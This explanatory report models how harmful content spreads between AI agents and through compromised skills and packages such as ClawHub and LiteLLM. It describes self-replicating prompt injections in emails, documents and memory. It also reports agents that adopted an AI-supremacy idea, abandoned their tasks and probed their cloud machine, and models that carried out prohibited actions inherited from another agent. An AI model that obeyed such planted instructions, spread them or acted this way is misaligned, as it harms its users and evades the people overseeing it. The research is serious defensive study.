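It can be very unrealistic to assume that all agents have the same number of contacts. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) mapped who commented on whose posts during the first 12 days of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that grew out of the OpenClaw community. The 14,067 accounts on the map had an average of about 15 contacts, but one had commented on posts by 3,473 others, and 46% of active accounts posted or commented only once.

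Two other studies found similar inequality. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. *MoltGraph* (2026) attributes 29% of engagement over a 30-day period to the top 1% of agents. Comments are an imperfect record of contact because an agent can read a post without commenting. Price and colleagues also note that they could retrieve at most 100 comments per post and that Moltbook did not reliably verify whether an account belonged to an agent or a person.

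Unequal contacts can raise R even if the average stays the same, because outbreaks tend to reach well-connected agents early. Suppose 90 agents have two contacts each and ten have 32, for an average of five. A message that follows a randomly chosen link reaches one of the ten 64% of the time. An agent reached this way has, on average, about 20 other contacts to pass the message to, compared with four if every agent had five contacts. With an adoption rate of 10%, R is about 2 in the unequal network and 0.4 in the equal one.

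The example assumes that the agents that receive the most also send the most. On Moltbook, none of the 20 accounts that commented the most were among the 20 that attracted the most comments. This separation could weaken the effect, although an agent that comments on thousands of posts has presumably read them.

Agents with equal numbers of contacts can also differ in how many others they affect. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports early R values between 1.3 and 2.1 from its experiments and uses a dispersion parameter to describe how much agents differ. When this parameter is well below 1, most affected agents affect few others or none, while a few affect many, a pattern known as superspreading.

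Superspreading makes large outbreaks rarer, but those that occur grow faster. With an R of 1.2 and a dispersion parameter of 0.2, about 68% of affected agents affect no other agent. Only about 6% of outbreaks keep growing, compared with 40% in the example with four contacts. A team that started ten test outbreaks in such a system would be more likely than not to see all ten die out, and might wrongly conclude that R was below 1.

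### Extra links, and a forum that everyone reads

Whether an extra link raises R depends on how agents divide their messages. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) compares two cases in a model where agents can also reject or correct a false claim. If every link carries the same exposure, R rises in proportion to the number of links. If each sender divides a fixed amount of exposure among its contacts, an extra contact weakens the other links and R stays the same.

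The links that make agents more accurate can also spread false claims. Niu and colleagues consider 32 agents that each have a 65% chance of being right and take a majority vote with their neighbours. An agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. With that many neighbours, and at the level of exposure the researchers chose, the reproduction number, R, is 0.64 if agents adopt one-third of the false claims they receive and 1.28 if they adopt two-thirds. At the higher adoption rate, no network can meet the accuracy target and keep R below 1.

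The researchers then tested six copies of grok-4.3. When they planted a false claim in one agent, an average of 0.67 other agents adopted it if that agent had two contacts, 1.33 if it had four and 1.67 if it had five. One-third of the contacts adopted the claim each time, so the extra contacts explain the whole increase. That one-third share resulted from the test's design, because the researchers showed each agent how reliable every source was and the model followed those figures in all 420 decisions. The experiment confirms that more contacts can mean more spread, but it does not show how easily agents would mislead one another in practice.

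A forum resembles the first case, since a post takes the same effort to write whether ten or ten thousand agents read it. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a study of language-model trading systems, Wang and Saxena (2026) calculate R as the number of agents that read each message multiplied by the chance that a reader follows it and passes it on. They use success rates from published tests of prompt injection for that chance. These rates are upper estimates, because an agent can obey an injected instruction without passing it on.

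| Model and chance per reader | Readers needed for R above 1 | Chance of a lasting outbreak with 10 readers | With 20 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10.7% | 10 | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.2% | 4 | 95% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 29.6% | 4 | 97% | over 99% |

On a forum that everyone reads, each post has as many readers as there are other members. Making every agent half as likely to adopt harmful content halves R, but R returns to its old level once the membership doubles. StockAgent, one of the 15 trading designs in the study, has such a forum. Even with the most resistant of the three models, R would exceed 1 once the forum had more than ten members. To keep R below 1 on a forum with 1,000 members, each reader's chance of adopting the content would have to be no more than about 0.1%.

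The model describes only the early phase of an outbreak. On a forum with 11 members, an outbreak soon runs out of new readers, so a "lasting" outbreak does not literally last. On a very large forum, agents are unlikely to read every post. If each agent reads only 50 posts a day, new members no longer add readers to every post, and R may stop rising with membership.

### When one neighbour is not enough

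In the epidemic models, a single exposure can be enough to affect an agent. But an agent that consults several others before deciding may change its answer only when enough of them disagree with it. The sociologist Duncan Watts proposed a threshold model for such situations, in which a node in the network changes only if the fraction of its neighbours that have changed exceeds a threshold (Whitney, 2009, *A Dynamic Model Of Cascades On Random Networks With A Threshold Rule*).

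If an agent changes once at least 25% of its neighbours have changed, an agent with three neighbours needs only one of them to change first, while an agent with ten needs three. Extra links therefore make each agent harder to change, whereas in the epidemic models they usually give an error more chances to spread.

According to Whitney's *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*, large cascades in this model occur only when the average number of neighbours per agent is between two limits. If agents average fewer than about one neighbour, the network splits into pieces too small for a large cascade. If they have too many, the cascade stops because most of an agent's neighbours are still unchanged when the first few change.

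*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studied a related process in simulations of 10,000 agents choosing between two words. Each agent based its choice on its last five exchanges. The simulations used records of how four language models choose given each possible memory of those exchanges, rather than querying the models live.

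After the agents had settled on one word, the researchers added a minority that always used the other. They looked for the smallest minority that could overturn the agreement in at least half of the runs. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, the median size of that minority was 3% when it held the best-connected positions, 16% when it was placed at random, and 35% when it held the least-connected ones.

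The effect of extra links depended on the model. To overturn the word the population normally preferred, a randomly placed minority of GPT-4o agents had to make up 12% of the population when each agent had four contacts, and 17% when everyone could talk to everyone. For Phi-4, the minority had to be 13% and 29%. Both results fit the idea that having many unchanged neighbours helps an agent resist. But for Llama 3.1, the required minority fell from 31% with four contacts to 24% with everyone connected. Agreeing on a word is much simpler than deciding an insurance claim, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

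Thresholds can make things worse if crossing one harms other agents. Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which each agent had to sell its shares after a 3% loss. The sales lowered the price and pushed more agents past their own thresholds. In 400 of 450 shocks, the price fell by more than half. Losses could spread without the agents reading one another's messages because they all traded at the same price.

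### Losses that pass between banks

Banks lend to one another, so a bank that cannot repay its debts leaves its lenders with a loss. Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe showed how to calculate the result in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001), and some of the stress tests that bank supervisors run build on their method. In their model, a bank repays everything it owes if it can. Otherwise it hands over all it has, dividing it among its lenders in proportion to its debts. Each bank's payment is the smaller of two amounts:

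payment = min(what the bank owes, its outside assets + what other banks pay it)

Outside assets are assets, such as mortgages, whose value does not depend on the other banks. Suppose bank A owes 100 to bank B, B owes 100 to bank C, and C owes 100 to its depositors. A has outside assets of 110, B has 20 and C has 30, so all three can pay. Then A's mortgages lose 50 in value.

| Bank | Outside assets after the loss | Receives | Owes | Pays | Owners' stake before and after |
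|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 10, then 0 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 20, then 0 |
| C | 30 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 30, then 10 |

B fails even though its own outside assets kept their value. C survives because its owners' stake was large enough to absorb the shortfall. The owners of the three banks lose 10, 20 and 20, which adds up to the original loss of 50, so the network has moved the loss around without increasing it. For the total to grow, the model would have to include, for example, legal costs when a bank fails or forced sales that push down prices.

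If C also owed money to A, each bank's payment would depend on the others', and there would be no obvious place to start the calculation. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and, under mild conditions, is unique. One way to find it is to assume that every bank pays in full, identify the banks that cannot, and recalculate until no more banks fail.

In *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2010), Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia examined how the number of links between banks affects the risk of failures spreading. In their main simulations, loans to other banks make up 20% of each bank's assets, divided equally among its borrowers. Its capital, which absorbs losses, is 4% of its assets, and it recovers nothing from a borrower that fails. A bank with four borrowers has lent 5% of its assets to each, so one failure brings it down. With eight borrowers, each loan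 is 2.5% of its assets, and the bank survives the first failure but not the second.

Bank failures spread as in the threshold model, with capital setting the threshold. In a dense network, most shocks don't spread because each lender bears only a small part of the loss. Occasionally, however, enough banks fail together to wipe out the capital of others, and failure then spreads through the many links to almost the whole system. Gai and Kapadia call such networks "robust-yet-fragile". A network that has absorbed many shocks can still fail as a whole, so its past record may give little warning.

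### What carries over from banks to agents

The idea of exposure applies fairly directly to agents. A decision agent that sees only the researcher's summary is like a bank that has lent everything to one borrower. Adding sources reduces the risk only if the agent compares them. Agents that aren't connected to each other can also fail together if they share a dependency, just as two banks with no loans to each other can both fail because of the same borrower.

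The financial models apply directly to trading agents. In Wang and Saxena's simulation of a market crash the size of the one in 2010, prices fell by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 agents that tended to sell when prices fell. Each agent reacted to a price that the others' sales had lowered, and no attacker had compromised any of them.

A bank's capital absorbs a known amount of loss, and losses from several borrowers add up. But there is no equivalent measure of how much bad information an agent can take in before it makes a wrong decision. It might ignore three doubtful statements and accept a fourth because of its wording, or become more suspicious with each one. Gai and Kapadia's result is therefore a reason to look for rare, system-wide failures in dense networks of agents, but it can't predict how many links would be dangerous.

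The total harm from a false statement can also grow with every copy, which cannot happen to losses in the basic Eisenberg–Noe model. When a bank fails to repay 100, its lenders divide a loss of 100 between them, whereas an agent that sends a false statement to ten others passes the whole statement to each of them.

Text also changes as agents pass it on, as it did in the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied. This is a problem for the epidemic models too. A false claim can become weaker, more convincing or simply different at each hop, so using a single adoption rate for every hop is a simplification. The false claim can also lead to an action, such as a wrong payment that stays in the insurer's claims history. A count of the agents that repeated the false claim would miss any agent that the payment later misled.

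## How far does harmful content travel between agents in experiments?

Researchers first demonstrated self-spreading attacks on language models in 2024. In a laboratory test called Morris II, one team sent a poisoned email into an AI email system they had built, and its assistants copied the harmful content into their own messages. The name refers to the Morris worm, which took down a tenth of the internet in 1988 (Dark Reading, *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*). In *Prompt Infection*, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari showed similar spread between agents that message one another directly.

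Two papers from August and September 2026 measured how far harmful content spreads between agents doing ordinary work, and their results look very different. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the risk is "real but currently limited". In the largest simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, planted content reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants.

### Agents that persuade one another

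Papadopoulos and colleagues put six coding agents in a shared workspace with a list of programming tasks. Each agent could edit files, keep notes in a memory file and send private messages, and each ran for 30 turns. The researchers gave one agent an idea to spread and took away all its tools except messaging. Two of the four ideas were fairly harmless ones, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems. The other two were the dominance of one country over the rest of the world and the supremacy of AI over people.

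The researchers used each agent's memory file to decide whether the agent had adopted the idea. At the end of each run, they warned the agents that they were about to lose their working context, which gave the agents a reason to write down whatever mattered most. Another language model then scored each file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which meant that the agent itself was clearly advocating the idea, counted as an infection. An agent that discussed whales for half the run but noted only the state of its code would count as uninfected.

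The AI-supremacy idea spread among agents that ran on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Agents that adopted it abandoned their programming and, in one case, began probing the cloud machine they ran on. The three resistant models did adopt the AI-welfare idea, so they were evidently open to persuasion by other agents and rejected only harmful content. Such resistance may not help against an ordinary business error, such as a false statement that an insurance policy covers spoiled food, because the error doesn't look harmful.

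The ideas spread much less when a second agent had to relay them. In one version of the test, the first agent could message only one other agent, which could reach the rest of the team. Adoption was low because that second agent usually failed to pass the idea on, though it did in some runs. The researchers had developed the ideas in teams where the first agent could reach everyone, so the ideas had not been selected for their ability to spread through a relay.

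Another experiment imitated a large network of strangers. Agents met briefly, exchanged messages and then lost their context, so an idea carried over to an agent's next session only if it was in a memory or configuration file. Both ideas and instructions to carry out a particular action could also spread this way. Agents without a task or identity of their own were more susceptible than agents with work to do.

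Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune to them, and few defences take less effort. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect such protections to come under more strain as agent systems grow, because a larger system gives an idea more opportunities to evolve into a form that spreads well.

### Assistants linked only by documents

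Each assistant in *Share-Borne AI Virus* works for one person, has a private memory, and is connected to the others only through the documents that people exchange. Suppose a customer asks an assistant to summarise a builder's report on storm damage and, a week later, to write a letter to the insurer. Harmful instructions planted in the report can enter the assistant's memory, reappear in the letter and then enter the memory of the insurer's assistant. To keep spreading, the instructions must persist in each new assistant's memory and then reappear in an unrelated piece of writing.

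The researchers tested this in 36 simulated settings with 3 to 12 assistants each. The settings covered six kinds of activity, including customer support, healthcare operations and social gatherings, at six levels of workload. Each run began with one poisoned document held by one assistant, and all the assistants in a run used the same model. The planted goals ranged from a false preference for a brand of drink to repeatedly running software the attacker chose. The researchers had developed the attack on 12 other settings and did not change it for the test.

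The paper counts the poisoned document's effect on the first assistant that reads it as hop 1, so content passes between assistants only from hop 2 on.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs reaching hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
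| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |

The first hop succeeded in 80% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and 78% with Kimi-K2.6, but the chain was almost twice as likely to continue through the fourth hop with Kimi-K2.6. A conventional security test would rate the two models about equally because it checks only whether an agent resists a poisoned document, which is the first hop.

The table understates the spread for the two most susceptible models because the simulation often ended while the chain was still active. This happened in 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After correcting for these early cutoffs, the researchers estimate that 85% of chains with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 73% with GPT-OSS-120B would still be active at hop 7. Chains with the other two models tended to end before the simulation did. The share of chains still active halved about every two hops with GPT-5.6 Luna and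 about every four with Kimi-K2.6.

Limited exposure was the main reason the harmful content didn't spread further. An assistant that read a contaminated document adopted its goal in 69% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna, 76% with Kimi-K2.6, 94% with GPT-OSS-120B and 100% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18% to 55% of the documents that unaffected assistants read were contaminated, depending on the model, because affected assistants often left the harmful content out of what they wrote. With an 18% chance of reading a contaminated document and a 69% chance of adopting its goal, about one reading in eight would affect a new assistant.

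### A few spreaders, and documents that stay in circulation

The researchers also ran each model in three larger settings, with 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps and three poisoned documents at the start. The content reached 90% to 100% of assistants with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77% to 97% with Kimi-K2.6 and 60% to 80% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Some chains were eight hops long. R was between 1.3 and 2.1 early on, then fell below 1 as fewer unaffected assistants remained.

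The number of affected assistants rose fairly steadily, by about one every two time steps, whereas a simple epidemic model with R above 1 predicts growth that speeds up at first. The assistants read and wrote only when their users asked them to, so the pace of human work limited how fast the outbreak spread. Agents that check a forum or an inbox on their own would not have this limit.

Across the 12 large runs, 53% of affected assistants affected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose documents had the most readers in its run.

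Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because a contaminated document can outlast any single session. One document in a DeepSeek-V4-Pro run kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps. It affected 14 assistants directly and, counting those further down the chain, accounted for 22 of the run's 30 cases. In another case, a chain stopped spreading for more than 20 steps, then resumed when someone's assistant opened an old file.

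Screening what enters memory looks more promising. The researchers used an existing classifier to check whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every memory that the main attack had contaminated, but also 4 of 24 harmless memories phrased like instructions. That is a false-positive rate of 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 36%. The rate for all memories would probably be lower, since many don't resemble instructions. The bigger uncertainty is how well the classifier would work against an attacker who knew about it. The attack had developed without having to get past such a screen, because the assistants' software had none by default.

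### Email, files and chat messages in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI trains its models partly against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI's note *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, published on 25 September 2026, compares some of GPT-Red's attacks to a computer worm. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no impact outside simulated tool calls.

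The cases involved email, files and Slack messages. In the simplest, an assistant followed a hidden instruction in an email to reply in Spanish, and its reply carried the same hidden text to the next reader. In another, the assistant deleted a report and left a copy of the attack in a file. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI had made self-copying one of the attacker's goals, although *Share-Borne AI Virus* says such injections "emerged" during training, which could suggest that they arose on their own. The note therefore shows that an automated attacker can find such injections if it looks for them.

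杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* that OpenAI published the finding because the type of injection was new, not because of any real incident. The company now includes self-copying attacks when training future models and expects those models to resist such attacks better.

Agents also encounter prompt injections outside the laboratory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count by Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of 506 posts on Moltbook within 72 hours that contained injections aimed at AI readers. The count measures exposure, not how many agents obeyed the posts or repeated them.

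### Taking over another agent's unsafe work

Harmful content can also reach an agent as unfinished work. Suppose the insurer's decision agent stops just after preparing a payment that company rules forbid. A replacement agent receives the record so far, including the pending payment, and an instruction to continue. It has to notice that the plan it inherited was wrong from the start.

Wu and colleagues built a test for this situation, RogueHandoff-20. Its 20 scenarios cover subjects including refunds, medical privacy, software releases and the shutdown of a model. Real unsafe records are hard to collect on demand, so the researchers generated them with a Qwen model whose refusals had been weakened. They gave each tested model three versions of every scenario: a legitimate task, a direct request for the prohibited action, and an inherited record in which another agent was about to carry it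 out. A model failed only if a log it could not alter showed that it had performed the prohibited action itself.

| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model's response to a direct harmful request is evidently a poor guide to what it will do with inherited work. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, nine scenarios changed from safe to harmful when the same goal arrived as unfinished work, and none changed in the other direction. Qwen3.8-27B already obeyed most direct requests, so its difference is too small to mean much. A version of GPT-5.5 from a third-party provider also had a higher rate of harmful responses with inherited work (53%) than with direct requests (21%), although it received the records in a different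 format.

The state in which the first agent left its work mattered more than the length of the record. When Wu and colleagues shortened the records, DeepSeek-V4-Flash never carried out the prohibited action, even when given three-quarters of the record. GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 6 of 60 runs with shortened records, and in all six the record still contained a complete action ready to be carried out. The researchers suggest several explanations but have not yet tested them separately. For example, the second agent may treat the first one's plan as already approved, or accurate observations in the record may make the prohibited action seem better justified than it is.

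DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no forbidden payments in its 60 shortened runs, but it never recovered and completed the task safely. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved. An insurer that counted only forbidden payments would give the agent a perfect score, even though customers would wait indefinitely for their money.

Wu and colleagues state that their results "do not establish natural rare-event rates or demonstrate an autonomous cascade". The unsafe work was synthetic and passed through a single handoff, and each model attempted each version of a scenario only once. Finding no failures in 20 legitimate tasks is also weak evidence of safety, because a true failure rate of nearly 14% could produce that result about one time in twenty.

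The same researchers tested whether supposedly separate agents could exchange information, a question raised by the OpenAI agents that shared an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. They examined 14 deployments of publicly available software for testing agents. In one, mini-SWE-agent, information moved intact between two containers meant for separate tasks. Harbor, which gives each project its own network, blocked the transfer. The researchers specified where the receiving container should look and used no language model, so they showed that a path existed but not that an agent would find it.

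### Why one study finds a limited risk and another finds wide spread

How far harmful content travels depends partly on how hard each research team worked on the attack and what it was aiming for. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a simple automated search that rewarded ideas for spreading through a well-connected team of agents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the search ran separately for each model and continued until the attack survived a second hop in settings the search had not used. This took 4,002 development jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers also tried Grok 4.6 but stopped after 571 jobs to save money, when about 20% of runs reached a second hop. They note that GPT-5.6 Luna had looked about as resistant at a similar stage.

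The four models in the main results are therefore the four for which the search succeeded. Their figures show what happens after an attacker has found something that works, but are little guide to how many attackers would get that far. For a defender, the effort the search takes matters as much as the final spread.

Default permissions also helped the document attack. OpenClaw, the software behind the assistants, allows access to public websites by default and doesn't screen what enters memory. The attack relied on assistants being able to send files to an outside service run by the attacker, which kept the harmful content from degrading as it spread. When assistants had to carry the content in memory alone, they shortened or reworded it, and it weakened at every hop. Strict limits on outgoing traffic would cut off the attacker's service but wouldn't stop the weaker attack through memory.

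Both papers gave their agents persistent memory, but it had more time to cause damage in the document experiments. The coding agents worked as a team on one project for 30 turns. The personal assistants in the document experiments kept the harmful goal in memory as they moved on to unrelated tasks, and they wrote it into new documents, where it stayed until someone read them. Because of this delay, a short test can end before the damage appears.

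The two papers tested different models, so their results can't be compared directly, but within each paper the choice of model had a large effect. In the document experiments, every assistant in a run used the same model, and the attacker had prepared the attack specifically for that model. If the assistants ran on different models, the content might fail at the first one that didn't use the targeted model. The experiments therefore resemble a company that uses one model throughout more closely than a group of companies that have each chosen their own.

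The papers also count different things. Papadopoulos and colleagues required an agent to advocate the idea clearly in its own notes. *Share-Borne AI Virus* counts an assistant as soon as its memory contains the planted goal, even if reworded. An assistant that noted a false preference for a soft drink and never mentioned it again would count in *Share-Borne AI Virus* but probably not in the Papadopoulos study. It would not count in RogueHandoff-20, which includes only completed prohibited actions.

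Counting only assistants that retained both the goal and the means of spreading it lowers the figure from 98% to 71% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 38% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Luna. But between 96% and 100% of the assistants in the broader count also sent their users' documents to the attacker's service, including those whose planted goal was harmless.

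## What happens when a shared tool, skill or package is compromised?

The attacks in those experiments travelled in messages and documents. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker instead compromises a component that many agents install, and can therefore reach agents that have no contact with one another. Two large supply-chain attacks affected AI agents in early 2026, one through ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, and the other through LiteLLM, a software package that lets a program call language models from many providers.

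### How to work out a component's reach

A component's direct dependencies are the components that it calls for itself. Its indirect dependencies are those that its dependencies need in turn. Suppose the insurer's three agents use three skills and three packages:

| Component | Depends directly on |
|---|---|
| Reader agent | Form-reading skill |
| Researcher agent | Weather skill |
| Decision agent | Payout skill |
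| Form-reading skill | Document parser |
| Weather skill | Web client |
| Payout skill | Weather skill |
| Document parser | Compression package |
| Web client | Compression package |

To find what a compromised component can affect, start with that component and add everything that depends on it directly. Then add everything that depends on those, and continue until a round adds nothing new. For the compression package, the rounds are:

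1. the document parser and the web client
2. the form-reading skill and the weather skill
3. the reader, the researcher and the payout skill
4. the decision agent

All eight other components depend on the compression package, although only two list it as a dependency. A compromised web client would affect four components, while a compromised document parser would affect only the form-reading skill and the reader.

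The parser can affect more than two agents, however, because the reader's output passes down the chain and can end in a payment. A full calculation therefore needs a second stage that traces the affected agents' messages and credentials to the other agents, data and systems they can reach. This gives an upper limit on the spread, since some agents may have an older, safe version of the component and a later agent may reject a bad message.

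*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an Agent Dependency Graph, which extends the usual model of package dependencies by recording each skill's level of access (none, read, write or administer). The access level matters because the number of affected components can be a misleading measure of how serious a compromise is. For example, only one agent depends on the payout skill, but that agent can move money.

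Bhardwaj also gives each skill a trust score and multiplies the scores along a chain of dependencies. A long chain therefore gets a low score even if each skill in it scores fairly well, just as a long chain of fairly reliable steps has a low overall success rate.

### What agents add to the software supply chain

Attackers have planted malicious code in software packages for years, but agents give them at least three advantages that ordinary programs don't.

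An ordinary program runs a package only where a programmer has written a call to it. An agent chooses its tools by reading their descriptions, and it may treat a description as an instruction, as Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *ClawHub Security Signals*. An attacker can therefore change what an agent does by editing a few sentences, without changing any code. A tool's provider can also rewrite its description after a user has approved it.

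Agents may also install components themselves. According to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), the security company Silverfort discovered in March 2026 that anyone could inflate a skill's download count on ClawHub. Silverfort pushed its own test skill to the top of the rankings. When OpenClaw's agent picked skills without a person's help, it favoured those with the most downloads. People also trust popular software, but they might notice an unfamiliar publisher.

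The third difference is that components often run with all of the agent's permissions. Bhardwaj reports that OpenClaw skills did so in early 2026, and that publishers did not have to declare which permissions a skill needed. Once installed, a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

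Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched the text of 64,324 ClawHub skills for signs of privileged actions, such as running system commands, using the network or reading credentials. They found at least one sign in 85% of the skills, and signs of system commands in 58%. A match shows only that a skill mentions an action, not that it performs it. The danger also depends on the agent's settings, so the same skill can be harmless on one computer and dangerous on another.

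### What 1.43 million skills depend on

The insurer could draw its graph because the example listed every dependency, but real skills rarely list all of theirs. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the dependency graph for nearly all public skills. They started from SkillsMP, a site that indexes skill files on the code-hosting service GitHub. It listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June 2026, and they downloaded 1,434,046 of them.

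Only 1.4% of these skills had a field for declaring dependencies, so the researchers wrote a program that looks for them in each skill's header, instructions and code. An installation command counts as strong evidence. If the text only mentions a package, the program checks whether the package exists and whether the context suggests that the skill needs it. It sets doubtful cases aside, then repeats the search on every skill and package it has found. On 500 skills that two people had labelled by hand, the program found 98% of the dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were correct.

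About 37% of the skills had at least one dependency. The most common were external services (22% of all skills), followed by packages (15%) and other skills (9%).

Most dependency graphs were small, but a few were very large. The median ratio of indirect to direct dependencies was 0.5, while in the top 1% it was above 130. The file for one skill, which designs web pages in the style of Windows 95, names three other skills and no packages, but following those three leads to 1,938 components, of which 1,754 are packages.

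A smaller example is rimraf, a JavaScript package for deleting files. It appears directly in 1,495 skills, and another 5,160 inherit it from skills they reuse. If rimraf were compromised, a search for its name would find fewer than a quarter of the 6,655 skills that depend on it.

Dependencies were also concentrated. The 20 most used skills received 14% of all links from one skill to another, and the 20 most used packages received about 9% of links to packages. Skills scored 0.925 and packages 0.944 on a scale from 0 (every component is used equally) to 1 (a single component receives every link). npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, was already known for its concentration and scores 0.87. An attacker therefore gains much more by compromising a popular component than a typical one. Defenders can also protect many skills by watching a few components closely.

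Of the skills with dependencies, 30% had a loop in their dependency graph, in which skills refer back to one another. One collection has 140 Bitcoin skills linked in this way. Removing a compromised skill may break the others, so the maintainers have to repair the whole collection.

The researchers then searched the graphs for known dangers.

| What the graph contained | Skills affected | Affected only through a dependency |
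|---|---|---|
| A skill publicly reported as malicious | 194 | 26 (13%) |
| Text resembling a command to run remote code | 6,097 | 3,888 (64%) |
| The package axios, which attackers once compromised | 3,413 | 3,345 (98%) |
| An MCP service reported as vulnerable or malicious | 29 | 27 (93%) |

The percentages are shares of the affected skills, not of all skills. The 194 skills in the first row make up about 0.01% of the collection. Most of the other rows show exposure rather than harm. A command to run remote code can be legitimate, and depending on axios was dangerous only while the registry offered the malicious version. The researchers were worried because the installation instructions often named no version, so an agent would have received whatever version the registry offered that day.

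The study maps what public skill files refer to, so it can show how far a compromise could spread through public skills. It can't show how many running agents the compromise would reach, because a public file may have no users and the study leaves out companies' private skills.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

At the end of January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on the ClawHub marketplace. The security company Koi (2026) then checked all 2,857 skills there and found that 341 were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

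Most of these skills had professional-looking documentation with instructions to install an extra program first. That program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers mainly exploited people's trust in the documentation, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have protected a user who followed the instructions. Some skills didn't need the extra program, including one that was disguised as a weather tool like the one the insurer's researcher might use. It stole the credentials the agent used to pay for AI services.

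Later counts differ widely because they measure different things.

| Count | Malicious | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, about 1 February | 341 | 2,857 skills then listed |
| Antiy, 5 February | 1,184 | Every package ever uploaded, including removed ones |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | More than 10,700 skills, as the marketplace grew |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 206 | 67,453 skills, latest public versions only |

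The second row comes from *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. It traced the 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. ClawHub listed 3,498 skills at the time, but it had already removed most of the malicious packages, so dividing 1,184 by 3,498 does not give the share of skills that were malicious. Unit 42 cites a figure from the security company Bitdefender, which found that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks were malicious.

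The share of skills found to be malicious was about 12% in Koi's first audit, at most 8% two weeks later and 0.3% at the end of May. It fell partly because skills were removed and partly because the marketplace grew to more than 20 times its earlier size. The May figure also comes from a different method. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, used the verdicts of ClawHub's automated reviewer, a language model. The reviewer labelled another 25,504 skills, or 38%, as suspicious. Its "malicious" label also covers some tools that ClawHub bans because they help users evade other websites' defences, though these tools may not harm the person who installs them.

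There are no good figures for the number of victims. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still available, with a total of 14,285 downloads. But a download does not show that anyone ran the program, and Silverfort later showed that the download counter was easy to inflate. Tencent reports 247,000 installations and $2.3 million stolen, but gives no source for either figure.

Removing a skill from ClawHub did not remove copies of it elsewhere. Months later, Jia and colleagues found two of the reported skills in a GitHub repository, where other skills in the same collection could still depend on them.

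### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

People install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, many without knowing it, because agent frameworks and MCP servers include it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. The attack had begun about a month earlier in Trivy, an open-source program that checks software for security flaws. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), a running account by Trivy's maintainer, Aqua Security, describes the early steps.

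- **Late February:** Attackers exploited a badly configured part of Trivy's automation on GitHub and obtained a privileged access token.
- **1 March:** The Trivy team disclosed the break-in and replaced its credentials, but missed some that still worked.
- **19 March:** The attackers used this remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected the labels of older, trusted versions of its GitHub component to malicious code.
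- **Soon afterwards:** LiteLLM's build system, the automated process that tests and publishes each release, ran the compromised Trivy as a routine security check. The same system held the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, and the attackers obtained them.
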